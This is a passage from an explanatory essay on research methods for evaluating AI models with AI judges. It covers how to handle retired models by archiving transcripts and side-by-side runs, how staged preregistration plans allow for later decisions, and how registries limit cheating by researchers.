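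Retired models are a harder problem because a team can't rerun them at any price. If the old judge is gone, the team can still have the new judge grade the old transcripts, which fills one of the two missing cells and gives one estimate of the change with the judge held fixed. If the old agent is gone, only its stored transcripts remain. Vaccaro therefore recommends archiving every input and output, and Kaplan kept every reply so he could apply another judge later. A team can avoid part of the problem by using an open model as the judge and storing its weights. When a provider announces a replacement, the team should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

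It is fair to worry that a plan fixed in advance will be too rigid, and Kaplan's study shows why. He fixed the main comparison for each experiment before running it, but his central finding came from an experiment in which he turned reasoning off after getting puzzling results with it on. If he had followed a single plan written at the start, he might never have run that experiment. Vaccaro's template allows for this with staged plans, in which researchers register a rule for each later decision. In a drift study, they could register a rule to use harder questions from a reserve set if more than 90% of the pilot answers are aligned. Researchers may also depart from the plan if they say so, and may explore if they label the results as exploratory.

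None of this stops a determined cheat, who could register a study after running it, or register ten versions and publish one. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and that another, OSF, makes every registration public after a delay. Vaccaro's template has researchers declare that they have not begun collecting data. Researchers could still lie, but the lie would be on record, whereas a researcher who leaves out a few failed prompts today breaks no stated rule.
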